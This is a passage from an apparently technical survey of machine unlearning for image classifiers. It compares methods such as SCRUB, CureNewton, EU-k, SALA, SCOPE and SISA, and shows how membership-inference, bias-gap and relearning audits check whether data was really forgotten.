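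The student shouldn't disagree with the teacher on an image that a retrained model would still label correctly. SCRUB's rewinding step corrects for this. The operator saves the student after every pass and assembles held-out images with the same mix of classes as the forget set. The final student's error on those images estimates the error that a model never trained on the forget set would make on it. The operator then goes back to the saved student whose error on the forget set is closest to that estimate. After a class erasure, the final student mislabels all the held-out images as well as the forget set, so no rewinding is needed.

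For 20 images of a CIFAR-100 class, rewinding lowered forget error from 29% to 23%, compared with 19.5% for retraining. For 10 images, it lowered the error only from 45% to 40%, compared with 19% for retraining. Rewinding also cannot help when SCRUB stops with a forget error that is too low.

In the FashionMNIST experiment, SCRUB came within about 1.2 points of retraining on all three measures for the class, but was up to 2.8 points off for the random subset. Its accuracy in matching retraining also depends on the network. For the 100 CIFAR-10 images, SCRUB's forget error was 41 points too high with ResNet-18 but less than 4 points too high with All-CNN, an older convolutional design.

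### Newton's update and its repair

Newton's method tries to jump straight to the retrained weights. It approximates the retain loss near the original weights by a quadratic function, using the gradient g and the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves. The lowest point of that function is at

w_new = w − H⁻¹g

If the original training converged, the gradients of all the training examples sum to zero, apart from any penalty on the weights. The retain set's gradient is then equal and opposite to the forget set's, so a Newton step on the retain loss follows the forget loss's gradient uphill, rescaled by the curvature. The step is short for a random subset, because its examples' gradients nearly cancel, and long for a class.

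The formula requires H to have an inverse, but in a trained network it usually doesn't, because the loss is completely flat in many directions. The loss is almost flat in many more, and in those directions the step can be far too large. Along each principal direction of the Hessian, the step is the gradient divided by the curvature. A gradient of 0.001 and a curvature of 0.000001 give a step of 1,000, far outside the region where the quadratic approximation holds.

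Bui and colleagues tried two standard remedies. The pseudoinverse ignores directions with exactly zero curvature but still divides by tiny curvatures. Damping adds a constant, here 0.001, to every curvature. On the random subset, the average update had length 3,709 with the pseudoinverse, 839 with damping and 0.36 with CureNewton. The pseudoinverse and damping both left the model with about 10% accuracy, which is what guessing among ten classes would give.

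CureNewton also uses damping, but adjusts the amount to the length of the step. With the constant L in its formula set to 1, the step along the nearly flat direction above is about 0.03 instead of 1,000. Fixed damping therefore failed here because 0.001 was too small. A larger fixed value might have worked, but the operator would have to find it, and the right value differs between requests.

CureNewton's theory assumes that the curvature of the loss changes smoothly with the weights, but the network's ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input, put kinks in the loss. Under that assumption, a large enough L keeps the approximation above the true retain loss everywhere, so minimising it cannot raise that loss. In the experiment, retain accuracy fell from 88.89% to 86.38% when the random subset was erased and from 89.85% to 88.65% when the class was erased. Accuracy isn't the same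 as loss, but the drops suggest that the approximation may not have stayed above the true loss.

Running time is a more practical objection. The network has 20,728 weights, so its Hessian has about 430 million entries, and CureNewton took 6,355 seconds, about a hundred times as long as retraining. The stochastic version samples some of the data and finds the step by gradient descent, computing only the product of the Hessian with a vector instead of building the whole matrix. It took 36 seconds, against 61 for retraining and 23 for SCRUB. Since it did about as well as the full method, there is little reason to use the full method outside research.

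The neural tangent kernel method in the table also changes the weights in a single calculated step, after approximating the network's outputs as a linear function of its weights. It hardly changed the model when erasing the random subset. When erasing the class, it left forget accuracy at 32%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. One might expect this if erasing the class required a weight change too large for a linear approximation.

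### Retraining only the last layers

EU-k freezes the first k layers of a network and retrains the rest on the retain set. Kurmanji and colleagues found that it often erased a whole class but could fail badly when erasing only part of a class. The table shows EU-k's forget error on CIFAR-10, with the retrained model's error in brackets.

| Network | Whole class | 100 images of the class |
|---|---|---|
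| All-CNN | 100% (100%) | 0.33% (25.67%) |
| ResNet-18 | 98.79% (100%) | 23.7% (29.67%) |

They suggest that the contrast may reflect where a network stores information about classes and about individual examples. Perhaps the late layers connect features to labels, so retraining them without a class removes the label. Traces of individual images would then be in the earlier layers. In All-CNN, the new last layers labelled nearly all of the 100 images correctly without having trained on them, apparently because the frozen layers still produced familiar features for those images. A model with no trace of the images would have got a quarter of them wrong.

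The ResNet-18 result fits this reading less well, because on the 100 images EU-k came within six points of full retraining. The difference may arise because how much of the network EU-k retrains matters more than where the network stores its memory of an image. EU-k retrained only the last block of each network, which holds about three quarters of the weights in ResNet-18 but probably a much smaller share in All-CNN.

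On the face dataset, EU-k with ResNet-18 left the error on an erased person's photographs at 4%, compared with nearly 100% after full retraining. This is surprising because layers trained without that person should not have learned to name them. However, Kurmanji and colleagues started the retrained block from weights already trained on other faces, and they describe that block as the only part that wasn't frozen. If the output layer after it was frozen, that layer may have kept the link from features to the person's name. Finding where the information is stored would require varying the number of retrained layers and starting them from random weights.

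### SALA: a target for every example

All the methods so far treat every forgotten example the same way, although a retrained model would correctly classify some with confidence and misclassify others. In November 2026 Xiao and colleagues proposed SALA (Sample-grained Likelihoods Alignment), an addition to existing methods that gives each example its own target.

The targets use the log-odds of the correct label, s = log(p / (1 − p)). For each training example SALA needs the mean μ and standard deviation σ of this score in two situations: among models that trained on the example and among models that didn't. Retained examples get the first pair as their target and forgotten examples get the second. The added loss is the weighted average of z², where

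z = (s − μ − εσ) / σ

The random offset ε, drawn once per example in each run, keeps the outputs from all equaling the mean, which would look unnatural.

Suppose models trained on a photograph give its label a probability of 0.99, and models trained without it give 0.80 on average. The log-odds are 4.6 and 1.4. If σ is 0.5 and the offset is zero, z starts at 6.4. Under SALA, the example counts as done when z is between −2 and 2, which means a probability between about 0.60 and 0.92. For an ordinary image the model never memorised, the two targets are nearly equal, so SALA leaves it almost alone. SALA thus does for single examples what RUM, described in the previous section, does for groups of examples with similar memorisation.

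A full run has four steps:

1. Estimate both targets for every training example, and mark the forgotten examples whose two targets lie furthest apart as hard.
2. Try several settings of the underlying method for a few steps each, and keep the one that brings the most examples within range.
3. Run that method with the added loss, giving the hard examples extra weight.
4. Stop when at least 95% of the retained, the forgotten and the hard examples are within range.

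To judge the result, Xiao and colleagues repeated unlearning many times and compared the unlearned and retrained models' scores on each image. Their measure is the fraction of the two score distributions that doesn't overlap, from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely separate). The table compares it on CIFAR-10 with ToW, an earlier score based on average accuracies. When a whole class is erased, their version of ToW leaves out forget accuracy because the formula would divide by the retrained model's forget accuracy, which is zero.

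| Method | Random fifth: ToW | Random fifth: non-overlap | Class: ToW | Class: non-overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SalUn | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.45 |
| SCRUB | 0.92 | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.39 |
| Fine-tuning with ℓ1 penalty | 0.88 | 0.34 | 0.99 | 0.27 |
| SalUn with SALA | 0.97 | 0.14 | 0.99 | 0.06 |

On the random subset, SalUn's average accuracy was close to a retrained model's, but its confidence on individual images almost never matched. Relabelling can cause this mismatch by lowering a model's confidence without changing its answer, as the boot example showed. The mismatch grew with batch size. SalUn's non-overlap was 0.56 when Xiao and colleagues erased 5% of the images and 0.91 when they erased half, while SALA's stayed between 0.09 and 0.11.

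The comparison favours SALA somewhat, because Xiao and colleagues tuned the other methods for ToW. But SALA also scored higher on ToW. It took 53 seconds on the random subset, compared with 222 for SalUn and 1,626 for retraining.

They also prove an upper limit on the non-overlap, about 0.10 with their settings, but the measured value is 0.14. Some of the excess is noise from estimating distributions with a limited number of runs, since even retraining scored 0.06. The proof also assumes exact targets and requires each example to be within range in 95% of runs, while the stopping rule only ensures that 95% of the examples are within range in one run. If the same 5% missed their targets every time, the rule would be satisfied, but those examples would have no guarantee.

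Training enough separate models to estimate the targets took 13 hours on CIFAR-10, compared with 23 minutes for one ordinary model. A faster procedure estimates them from a single training run. It trains a model briefly on all the data, splits the data in half and trains a copy of the model on each half, then averages the two copies and trains the result a little more. Each example is missing from the half used to train one of the copies, so that copy shows how a model behaves without it. However, the operator has to plan for this before training the original model.

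The targets that take less compute are also doubtful for class erasure. If the split is random, each half contains trucks, so neither copy shows how a model behaves after all trucks are erased. With these targets, the non-overlap for an erased class was between 0.25 and 0.27, no better than the ℓ1 penalty achieved without SALA.

### SCOPE: removing a class's directions

Unlike the examples in a random subset, the examples in a class lie close together in the network's internal representation. Let z be the list of values computed just before the final layer, and w_c the final layer's weights for class c, so that the score for c is w_c · z. Even if a model never outputs "T-shirt", its values of z may still set T-shirts apart, and anyone who can read those values can train a new final layer that recognises T-shirts. *SCOPE* (Cai, Kim and colleagues, August 2026) describes a method for preventing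 this.

Several earlier methods delete certain directions from each input's representation z. If the columns of a matrix Q are perpendicular unit vectors along those directions, the model replaces z with z − QQᵀz. To make several erased classes indistinguishable from one another, the deleted directions must include all the differences between the classes' average representations. These differences span a subspace U.

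Deleting U can harm the retained classes. Cai and colleagues measure the harm by the average squared change in each retained class's score on retained inputs, added up over those classes. They prove that for any fixed linear map that deletes the erased classes, this cost is at least

Σ_r ‖P_U w_r‖² = Σ_i cos²θ_i · ρ_i

where the first sum runs over the retained classes and P_U w_r is the part of w_r that lies in U. On the right, the θ_i are the angles between U and the subspace spanned by the retained classes' weights, and ρ_i measures how strongly those classes use the direction in question. The proof assumes that each class has a normal distribution with the same spread, and this form of the result also assumes that retained representations are equally large in every direction.

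For example, suppose two erased classes have average representations (1, 0) and (−1, 0). They differ only in the horizontal coordinate, x, so the method must delete it. A retained class with weights (3, 4) has the score 3x + 4y, which becomes 4y. If x² averages 1, the mean squared change in the score is 9. In the theorem's terms, cos²θ is 9/25 and ρ is 25. The score of a retained class with weights (0, 4) doesn't change. The limit is exact because deleting less would leave the erased classes distinguishable, and deleting more can only increase the change in the retained classes' scores.

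The cost is unavoidable only for a map that treats all inputs alike. SCOPE adds a gate g that depends on the input:

z_new = z − g(z)QQᵀz, with g(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−τm(z)))

Here m(z) is the highest score among the erased classes minus the highest among the retained ones, and τ sets how sharply the gate switches. With τ = 1, the gate is 0.98 when m(z) = 4 and 0.02 when m(z) = −4. SCOPE therefore removes the directions almost entirely from T-shirt inputs and hardly at all from bag inputs. It calculates Q from the forgotten data and needs neither retained data nor further training.

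Cai and colleagues tested it on images, faces and voices. In one experiment they erased ten speakers from a voice-recognition network and then trained a new final layer on the altered representation. This layer recognised the remaining speakers with 80.9% accuracy without the gate and 92.4% with it, and recognised none of the erased speakers in either case. When they varied the number of classes, the theorem's formula also closely predicted the measured damage from fixed deletion.

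The theorem doesn't apply to the most common test of class erasure, which erases only one class. With one class, there are no differences between erased classes, so U is empty and the minimum harm is zero. SCOPE still works on one class, but the argument that fixed deletion must do harm applies only to two or more.

A more serious limitation is that SCOPE leaves the original weights unchanged. The gate even depends on them to recognise a T-shirt before suppressing it. Anyone who obtains the model can remove the gate and recover the original. SCOPE protects against people who see only the altered representation, so in this respect it is like hiding a label, but more thorough.

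SCOPE also erases more than retraining would. After Cai and colleagues retrained a face-recognition network without 20 of its 200 people, a simple classifier could still use the network's representations to tell those 20 apart with 89.6% accuracy, because a network that distinguishes 180 faces can distinguish new ones too. After SCOPE, accuracy was 0.7%, below the 5% expected from guessing. This is useful if nobody should be able to identify those people, but it is far from matching a model that never trained on them.

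SCOPE has no counterpart for random subsets, because a random subset has no direction of its own to delete and no score that a gate could use to identify the forgotten images.

### Does any method win everywhere?

The results above don't point to a single best method. SCRUB came closest to retraining when Bui and colleagues erased a class of FashionMNIST, but the two versions of CureNewton came closest when the team erased a random subset. In the SALA comparison on CIFAR-10, fine-tuning with the ℓ1 penalty had the best ToW of the three unaided methods for erasing a class but the worst for erasing a random subset. *MUBox*, a broad comparison of unlearning methods by Li, Wei and Thuraisingham (2025), similarly found that even leading methods worked inconsistently across scenarios.

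The purpose of the removal changes the ranking again. SCRUB overshot badly on the 100 CIFAR-10 images with ResNet-18, but did best when Kurmanji and colleagues swapped the labels of 50 images in each of two classes and then erased those 100 images. SCRUB pushes the model hard away from its old answers, which helps when those answers were wrong. The swapped labels had raised the test error on the two classes to 56%. Retraining lowered it to 24% and SCRUB to 19%, but NegGrad+ lowered it only to 47.5% and fine-tuning to 52%.

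An operator's choice of settings can matter more than the choice of method. Xiao and colleagues ran SalUn on CIFAR-10 with five learning rates between 0.0001 and 0.1, and its ToW varied by 0.55. The best and worst of the three tuned methods differed by only 0.07 on the random subset. The tuning relied on ToW, which requires a retrained model that an operator would not have. SALA's quick trial of settings doesn't need a retrained model and cut the variation to 0.03, but the operator must already have the targets.

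## How can one check that a batch has been forgotten?

Forget accuracy is the easiest thing to measure after unlearning, but it is weak evidence that a model has forgotten either a random subset or a whole class. In a random subset, any competent model labels some images correctly because they are easy, and nearly every model gets some others wrong because they are odd. Di, Yu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Adversarial Machine Unlearning* that accuracy on such images may not reflect how much a model has forgotten. After class erasure, accuracy on the erased class should be zero, but an operator can achieve this by changing a single number in the network. Membership inference attacks are more informative for random subsets, and tests of the network's internal features are more informative for classes.

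### The basic membership inference attack

A network usually has a lower loss on images it trained on than on new ones, and the basic attack exploits this difference. Kurmanji and colleagues carry it out in three steps:

1. Run the unlearned model on the forgotten images and on an equal number of test images, and record the loss for each image.
2. Train a simple classifier on four fifths of these losses to tell the two groups apart.
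3. Measure its accuracy on the remaining fifth, repeat this for each fifth, and average the results.

The classifier receives one number per image, so it effectively picks a threshold and assigns the images on one side to the forget set. The ideal result for the operator is 50% accuracy, which is what guessing would give.

The tester uses a list of the forgotten images to train the classifier, but a real attacker usually has no such list. Di and colleagues describe how the attacker instead trains a substitute model on similar data and learns from it how training images differ from new ones.

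The result also depends on luck when the batch is small. The accuracy of pure guessing would average 50%, with a standard deviation of about 3.5 points for 100 forgotten and 100 test images and about 11 points for ten of each. When Kurmanji and colleagues erased ten images of a CIFAR-100 class, the attack's accuracy averaged 58% on the original models and 45% on the retrained ones. But the retrained models' results had a standard deviation of 19 points, which makes the test too noisy to show whether a model has forgotten ten images.

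### How forgetting too much exposed the images

In their main privacy experiment, Kurmanji and colleagues erased 100 images of one CIFAR-10 class and kept the rest of the class in the retain set. The table shows how accurately the attack separated these images from unseen images of the same class.

| Model | ResNet-18 | All-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.33% | 71.40% |
| Retrained | 54.00% | 48.73% |
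| Fine-tuning | 64.00% | 74.97% |
| NegGrad+ | 66.67% | 70.03% |
| EU-k | 53.00% | 51.60% |
| Bad-T | 59.67% | 77.67% |
| SCRUB | 78.00% | 54.30% |
| SCRUB with rewinding | 58.67% | 54.30% |

On ResNet-18, SCRUB made the forgotten images easier to identify than they were before unlearning. The attack can identify images by either unusually low or unusually high losses. The original model had low losses on these images because it had trained on them. SCRUB raised the losses so much that the model mislabelled 70.3% of the images, compared with 29.7% for a retrained model. If the model still mislabelled only about 30% of unseen images of the class, an attacker could treat every mislabelled image as forgotten and be correct about 70% of the time. The actual attack was about eight points more accurate, probably because losses carry more detail than right or wrong answers.

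Rewinding the model to an earlier state with a more ordinary forget error lowered the attack's accuracy to 58.67%. The remaining gap of 4.67 points from the retrained model is small enough to be chance with so few images. All-CNN needed no rewinding, because SCRUB's forget error was already within four points of the retrained model's. ResNet-18 also needed none when Kurmanji and colleagues erased the whole class. In that test, the attack's accuracy was 71.10% on the original model, 52.20% after SCRUB and 49.33% after retraining.

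The attack on All-CNN after EU-k was right only 51.60% of the time, which is surprisingly low. As the previous section described, this network still labelled nearly all of the 100 images correctly. If it mislabelled about a quarter of unseen images of the class, an attacker could be right 62% of the time by guessing that correctly labelled images were forgotten and mislabelled ones were unseen. Either the two experiments used different settings or the attack missed an obvious difference. Researchers should therefore report plain accuracies next to attack results.

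### The likelihood-ratio attack

The basic attack applies the same loss threshold to every image, although some images are hard for any model. A photo of a cat half hidden behind a sofa may have a high loss even after the model has trained on it. The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA) accounts for this by comparing the model's output on each image with the outputs of other models trained with and without that image.

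In the usual version, the attacker trains many "shadow models" on random parts of a dataset, so that some models train on each image and others don't. For each image, the attacker collects the probabilities that the shadow models give its correct label and converts them to log-odds. The attacker then fits one normal distribution to the log-odds from models that trained on the image and another to those from models that didn't, and checks which distribution better fits the output of the model under attack.

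Kurmanji and colleagues adapted the attack to unlearning by changing the first distribution. It now describes models that were trained on the image and then made to unlearn it with the method under test. The attacker has to decide whether the model has unlearned the image or was never trained on it.

For example, suppose a photograph's log-odds average 2 after unlearning and 1 in models that never used it, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both cases. These averages correspond to probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.73. If the model under attack gives log-odds of 1.9, that value is about five times as likely after unlearning as in a model that never used the photograph, so the attacker concludes that someone had it erased.

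This attack takes a lot of computation. Kurmanji and colleagues trained 256 shadow models, each on a random half of CIFAR-10. They ran every unlearning method on each model with 10,000 forget sets of 200 images from one class, or about 2.5 million runs per method. To save time, they replaced SCRUB's rewinding with a filter that discarded runs whose forget error was too far from the error on unseen images of the class.

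They judged the attack mainly by how many forgotten images it identified while wrongly flagging very few unseen ones, because average accuracy can hide a serious leak. An attacker who identifies 5% of the forgotten images with certainty and guesses on everything else is only about 51% accurate on equal numbers of forgotten and unseen images, but those 5% have no privacy.

By this measure, SCRUB with the filter left the fewest traces, and NegGrad+ also did well. EU-k improved on the original model only slightly and not reliably. Under the basic attack, NegGrad+ had looked about as exposed as the original model, and EU-k about as private as a retrained one. The experiments also differed in batch size and amount of training data, so the stronger attack may not be the only reason the results changed. Still, a good result against the basic attack is not enough to show that a batch has been forgotten.

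Di and colleagues build an attack into the unlearning method. Their objective adds the attacker's success to the loss on the retain set. At each step they calculate how the best attack would respond to a change in the model's weights, and adjust the weights to make that attack less successful. They assume that if a sophisticated attack cannot distinguish the forgotten images from test images, the influence of the forgotten images is gone. This assumption is less convincing when the operator has optimised the model against the same attack, because other attacks may still work. The operator therefore needs a different attack for the final check.

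### Models that barely overfit

Membership inference depends on a difference between a model's outputs for training images and for new ones, so it works best on overfitted models. Kurmanji and colleagues trained without data augmentation, the use of randomly altered copies of images to make memorisation harder, and they acknowledge that their original models overfitted more than a state-of-the-art model would. Their ResNet-18 made no errors on its training images but mislabelled 16.6% of the test images.

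The FashionMNIST network of Bui and colleagues hardly overfitted. Before unlearning, it correctly labelled 88.85% of the random subset and 87.84% of the test images. An attacker who assumed that only correctly labelled images had been used in training would be right just 50.5% of the time. Using losses might work slightly better, but the basic attack would probably come close to the ideal 50% even before any unlearning.

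A tester should therefore run the attack on the original model first. If it fails there, its failure on the unlearned model is no evidence of forgetting. A likelihood-ratio attack may still identify some training images, because a low average memorisation score can hide a few strongly memorised images, which are also the ones for which unlearning matters most.

### Choosing the unseen images for a class

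An ordinary test set is the right comparison for a random subset, because both contain roughly the same mix of classes, but not for an erased class. For example, a FashionMNIST model retrained without T-shirts mislabels all 6,000 forgotten T-shirts and labels 81.29% of the test images correctly. An attacker who treated every mislabelled image as forgotten would be right about 90.6% of the time, even though the model never trained on a T-shirt. The attacker would be detecting only that the model cannot recognise T-shirts, which was the purpose of the erasure.

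Kurmanji and colleagues avoid this confusion by taking the test images from the same class as the forgotten ones, and Bui and colleagues follow them. The retrained model gets unseen T-shirts wrong as well, so the same attacker would be right only half the time. FashionMNIST has 1,000 test images per class, so a balanced comparison would use 1,000 of the forgotten T-shirts. Chance would then change the attacker's accuracy by about one percentage point.

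In *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, Kim, Cha and Kim (2025) use another common version of the attack. They train a classifier to separate retained images from unseen ones by the model's confidence, then apply it to the forget set. An unlearning method scores higher when the classifier labels more of the forget set as unseen. If the classifier relies on confidence in the correct label, any method that suppresses an erased class's label will score close to 100%, whatever remains of the class in the rest of the network.

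Comparison with unseen images of the same class shows only whether the model treats the T-shirts it trained on differently from other T-shirts. A model that recognised all T-shirts equally well would pass, so the tester also has to check whether the model can still recognise T-shirts.

### Reaching zero accuracy through the final layer

The final layer adds a constant, called the bias, to each class's score. Each class has its own bias, which is the same for every image. Suppose a picture of a T-shirt scores 12 for "T-shirt" and 7 for "shirt". Subtracting 15 from the "T-shirt" bias lowers that score to −3, so the model answers "shirt". The features, which are the values the final layer receives from earlier layers, haven't changed, and adding 15 back to the bias restores the original model exactly.

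Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Classification-Head Bias in Class-Level Machine Unlearning*, tested whether the usual measurements would reveal this trick in ResNet-18 networks. They subtracted a constant between 10 and 25 from one class's bias and measured accuracy on test images.

| Dataset | Erased class, before and after | Other classes, before and after | Other classes, retrained model |
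|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.20% → 0% | 95.53% → 96.14% | 95.67% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.00% → 0% | 76.49% → 76.56% | 77.18% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 52.00% → 0% | 65.18% → 65.26% | 66.36% |

Accuracy on the other classes rises slightly because the model can no longer mistake their images for the erased class. On CIFAR-10, the change took 0.018 seconds, while retraining took 1,972 seconds. Judged only by forget accuracy, retain accuracy and running time, this trick would be among the best class-erasure methods.

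Retraining also lowers the bias, for the reason explained earlier, so a lower bias does not by itself prove cheating. The size of the change is more informative. Zheng and colleagues use a score equal to 1 / (1 + g), where g is the gap between the average bias of the erased classes and that of the retained ones. Their CIFAR-10 scores correspond to a gap of 0.03 in the original model, 0.16 after retraining, 0.64 after SCRUB and 15 after the trick.

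They prefer a small gap because a large one lets anyone who inspects the final layer tell which class is missing. They propose two remedies. The first briefly trains the model on the forget set with the update to the erased class's bias reversed, then repairs the model on the retain set. The second adds a penalty whenever that bias falls below a chosen floor. Both reduce accuracy on the forget set to zero and leave a gap of about 0.03.

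This gap is smaller than the retrained model's, so the remedies conceal the erasure better than retraining does. That has limited value if people can query the model, since they may notice that it never gives one of its labels. More importantly, both remedies spread the change over the final layer's weights and biases but freeze every earlier layer, so a model can pass the bias test while its features retain all their information about the class's appearance.

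### Do the features change?

Kim and colleagues examined the features directly, on a much larger scale than most earlier work. They trained networks on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, about 1.28 million images, and erased 100 randomly chosen classes. They then compared the features of the original, retrained and unlearned networks using centred kernel alignment (CKA). To compare two networks, one tabulates how similar each pair of images is according to each network's features. CKA measures how well the two tables agree, and a score of 1 means that both networks arrange the images in the same way.

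Every unlearned ResNet-50 was more similar to the original network than to the retrained one, including those whose accuracies nearly matched the retrained network's. This alone does not prove that unlearning failed, because an unlearned network starts from the original's weights while a retrained network starts from random ones. A fair target for similarity must therefore allow for the variation between random starts that Yong and colleagues measured.

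In a second, more convincing comparison, Kim and colleagues ran each unlearning method twice, once on the whole network and once on only the final layer. For many methods, the two versions had similar features and similar accuracies, so changing all the layers had achieved little more than changing the last one. They suspect that training produces the required outputs in the easiest way, by adjusting the final layer and leaving the features mostly alone.

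Some methods failed in the opposite way. After gradient ascent, random relabelling or SalUn, the network's features resembled neither those of the original network nor those of the retrained one. Images of the erased classes were scattered among the others, whereas in the retrained network they still formed distinct clusters. The retrained face-recognition network described earlier could also still tell the erased people apart. Scattering the images therefore departs from the result of retraining, even though it looks like thorough forgetting.

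Kim and colleagues also argue that erasing random classes makes the test too easy. If the operator removes one breed of dog, the network can still learn features for dogs from the remaining breeds, so the original and retrained networks may hardly differ. They propose erasing the classes that most resemble a separate task. For a dataset of 200 bird species, for example, they erase the 100 most closely related ImageNet classes. They then use the network's features to find the five labeled bird photographs most similar to each new one, and give the new photograph the most common label among them. An unlearned network should do about as well at this as a retrained one.

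One method multiplies accuracy agreement by CKA similarity to get a single score. If the unlearned network's accuracy on birds differs from the retrained network's by 5 percentage points and the CKA similarity is 0.80, the score is 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76. This method does not require training another layer, but the tester still needs a retrained network for comparison.

### Trying to bring the class back

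Another way to test the features is to see how easily someone could restore the class. In September 2026, Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, introduced an audit that needs only the unlearned model and the name of the erased class. It uses no real images and proceeds as follows:

1. Generate many random lists of numbers of the kind that the final layer receives as features, and record which label the final layer gives each one.
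2. For each retained class, keep the most confidently labelled lists as examples of that class.
3. Take the least confidently labelled lists and relabel them as the erased class.
4. Train only the final layer on these artificial examples, then test the model on real images.

Random numbers can teach a model to recognise T-shirts. Lists with low confidence tend to lie near the boundaries between the retained classes. Real images of an erased class also tend to receive low confidence, because they fit none of the remaining labels well. Training on the relabelled lists moves the weights for "T-shirt" towards the average of those lists. Dehghani and colleagues prove that a single training step raises the T-shirt score relative to another class's, on average over real T-shirts, if the dot product of this average and the average T-shirt's features is larger than a correction term. Roughly, the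 two averages must point in the same direction. The artificial lists do not have to resemble real T-shirts in any other way.

They applied the audit to ResNet-18 networks after erasing each CIFAR-10 class in turn. The table gives the average accuracy on unseen images of the erased class and the bias gaps, which are calculated from Zheng and colleagues' scores for a single erased class.

| Method | Bias gap | Erased-class accuracy before audit | Erased-class accuracy after audit |
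|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0.16 | 0% | 32.7% |
| NegGrad+ | 0.14 | 0% | 23.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 0.07 | 0% | 32.0% |
| SCRUB | 0.64 | 0% | 33.2% |
| Random relabelling | 0.05 | 12.8% | 71.6% |
| SalUn | 0.06 | 8.4% | 80.9% |
| DELETE | not tested | 0% | 95.2% |
| Bad-T | not tested | 1.1% | 96.2% |

DELETE, a method that trains a model on outputs adapted from the original, did almost perfectly by the usual measures, with zero accuracy on the erased class and 95.0% on the others, where the retrained model scored 95.2%. After the audit, it recognised the erased class about as well as the original model had, while its accuracy on the other classes fell by about four points.

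The audit raised the retrained model's accuracy on the erased class from zero to 32.7% on average, and to 54.1% for one class, although that model had never trained on the erased class. A network that has learned to distinguish cars, ships and aeroplanes has features that also help to separate trucks from them. Recovered accuracy is therefore evidence that a class survived unlearning only if it exceeds the retrained model's. SCRUB's 33.2% is close to the retrained average, so there is no sign on CIFAR-10 that SCRUB left more behind than retraining did, whereas Bad-T and DELETE clearly did.

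Dehghani and colleagues quantify the excess with a relearning score, the harmonic mean of the gain in accuracy on the erased class and one minus the loss in accuracy on the other classes. The average accuracies give a score of about 0.49 for the retrained model and 0.95 for Bad-T. The difference of 0.46 is the evidence that Bad-T left traces of the erased class, and the 0.95 alone would overstate them because the retrained model also relearns the class to some extent.

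Lower recovery than the retrained model's is not necessarily better. NegGrad+ had the lowest recovery in the table, and for one class that Dehghani and colleagues plotted, it had scattered the images across several clusters. As in the ImageNet experiment, this suggests that the method damaged the features more than retraining would.

The table also shows that the bias gap is a poor measure of what remains in the features. SalUn had a small gap but a high recovery, while SCRUB had the largest gap of these methods and recovered no more than the retrained model. The two studies trained their networks separately, so the columns are not exactly comparable, but even the rankings of the methods are not similar.

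Results for one dataset may not hold for another. On CIFAR-100, the audit raised accuracy on the erased class to 46.7% for the retrained model and 75.0% for SCRUB, so SCRUB no longer matched the retrained model. For SalUn, which had done badly on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose to only 35.7%.

An audit that recovers nothing doesn't prove that the class is gone. When Dehghani and colleagues used DELETE to erase five CIFAR-100 classes at once, their audit recovered nothing, but an earlier attack that uses a few real images of the erased classes raised accuracy on them to 39.0%, compared with 8.2% for the retrained model. When several classes are missing, the auditor has to guess which artificial examples belong to which class, and Dehghani and colleagues consider this version of the audit more fragile. The audit also examines only the features that enter the final layer, so it can miss information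 in earlier layers. A successful recovery doesn't show that the network has memorized any particular training image.

### Checks for each kind of batch

For a random subset, a tester can start by comparing forget accuracy with accuracy on unseen images from all classes. The tester should then run a membership inference attack, first on the original model to confirm that there is something to detect, then on the unlearned one. If individual privacy matters, the tester should focus on the images with the highest memorisation scores and use a likelihood-ratio attack if there is enough compute. An audit that tries to recover a forgotten class label is of little use here, because the model still predicts every class.

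A different relearning test can work for random subsets. Dehghani and colleagues cite work by Siddiqui and colleagues in which fine-tuning on retained images alone reversed the unlearning of individual examples. The tester would fine-tune the unlearned model the same way and check whether it regains its old answers on the forgotten images. A retrained model needs the same fine-tuning for comparison, because it too may improve on forgotten images that resemble the retained ones.

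If a batch contains only part of a class, the unseen images used for comparison must come from that class. If it contains different shares of several classes, the unseen images should have the same mix. In both cases, very high error on the forget batch is a warning sign.

For a whole class, zero forget accuracy is necessary but not sufficient. The tester should also compare the erased class's bias with that of a model retrained without the class. This takes almost no time and exposes the crudest trick, which is to lower the bias until the model never predicts the class. A relearning audit or a comparison of features can then show whether the rest of the network has changed. These internal tests matter most when someone else will receive the weights or use the network's features for another task.

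Most of these checks work best with a retrained model as a control, even for people who reject retraining as the definition of forgetting. An operator who unlearns to avoid retraining won't have a control for every request, but can retrain a few times while choosing a method and afterwards use the checks that need less compute. The control has to match the batch. A model retrained without a random tenth of the images was still trained on every class, so it can't be used to measure how easily a model would relearn a missing class.

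## Is it better to remove points together or one request at a time?

Removing points together usually takes less computation, but handling each request as it arrives removes people's data from the model sooner. Experiments show no consistent difference in accuracy between the two. Formal guarantees tend to weaken as more points are removed, whether in one batch or in a long sequence.

### The arithmetic of sharded training

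The saving is easiest to calculate for SISA, the exact method mentioned at the start that splits the training data into separate parts. The name stands for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, describe how it works:

1. Divide the N training examples at random into S equal parts, called shards.
2. Train a separate model on each shard, without passing any information between the models.
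3. Within each shard, add the data in slices, and save the weights before each new slice.
4. To classify an input, let the models vote or average their probabilities.

To remove an example, the operator finds the shard that contains it, restores that shard's model to the weights saved before it trained on the example's slice, and resumes training without the example. The other models never used the example, so they can stay as they are. With 20 shards, one removal takes about a twentieth as long as full retraining. Slicing reduces the remaining time by up to a third on average.

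Now suppose K requests arrive, each equally likely to fall in any shard. One request misses a given shard with probability 1 − 1/S, and all K miss it with probability (1 − 1/S)^K. The expected number of shards hit is therefore

S(1 − (1 − 1/S)^K)

With 20 shards, 10 requests hit about 8 shards, and 60 requests hit about 19. An operator who processes the requests as a batch retrains each of those shards once, however many requests fell in it. An operator who processes them one at a time retrains a shard for every request. Bourtoule and colleagues derive the expected number of examples to retrain on in each case:

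one at a time: (N/S + 1/(2S) − 1)K − K²/(2S)

one batch: N(1 − (1 − 1/S)^K) − K

The table applies these formulas to 50,000 images split into 20 shards, without slicing, and compares SISA with retraining a single undivided model. Each figure is the number of images in one training pass, summed over all the retraining.

| Requests | SISA, one at a time | SISA, one batch | Undivided model, one at a time | Undivided model, one batch |
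|---|---|---|---|---|
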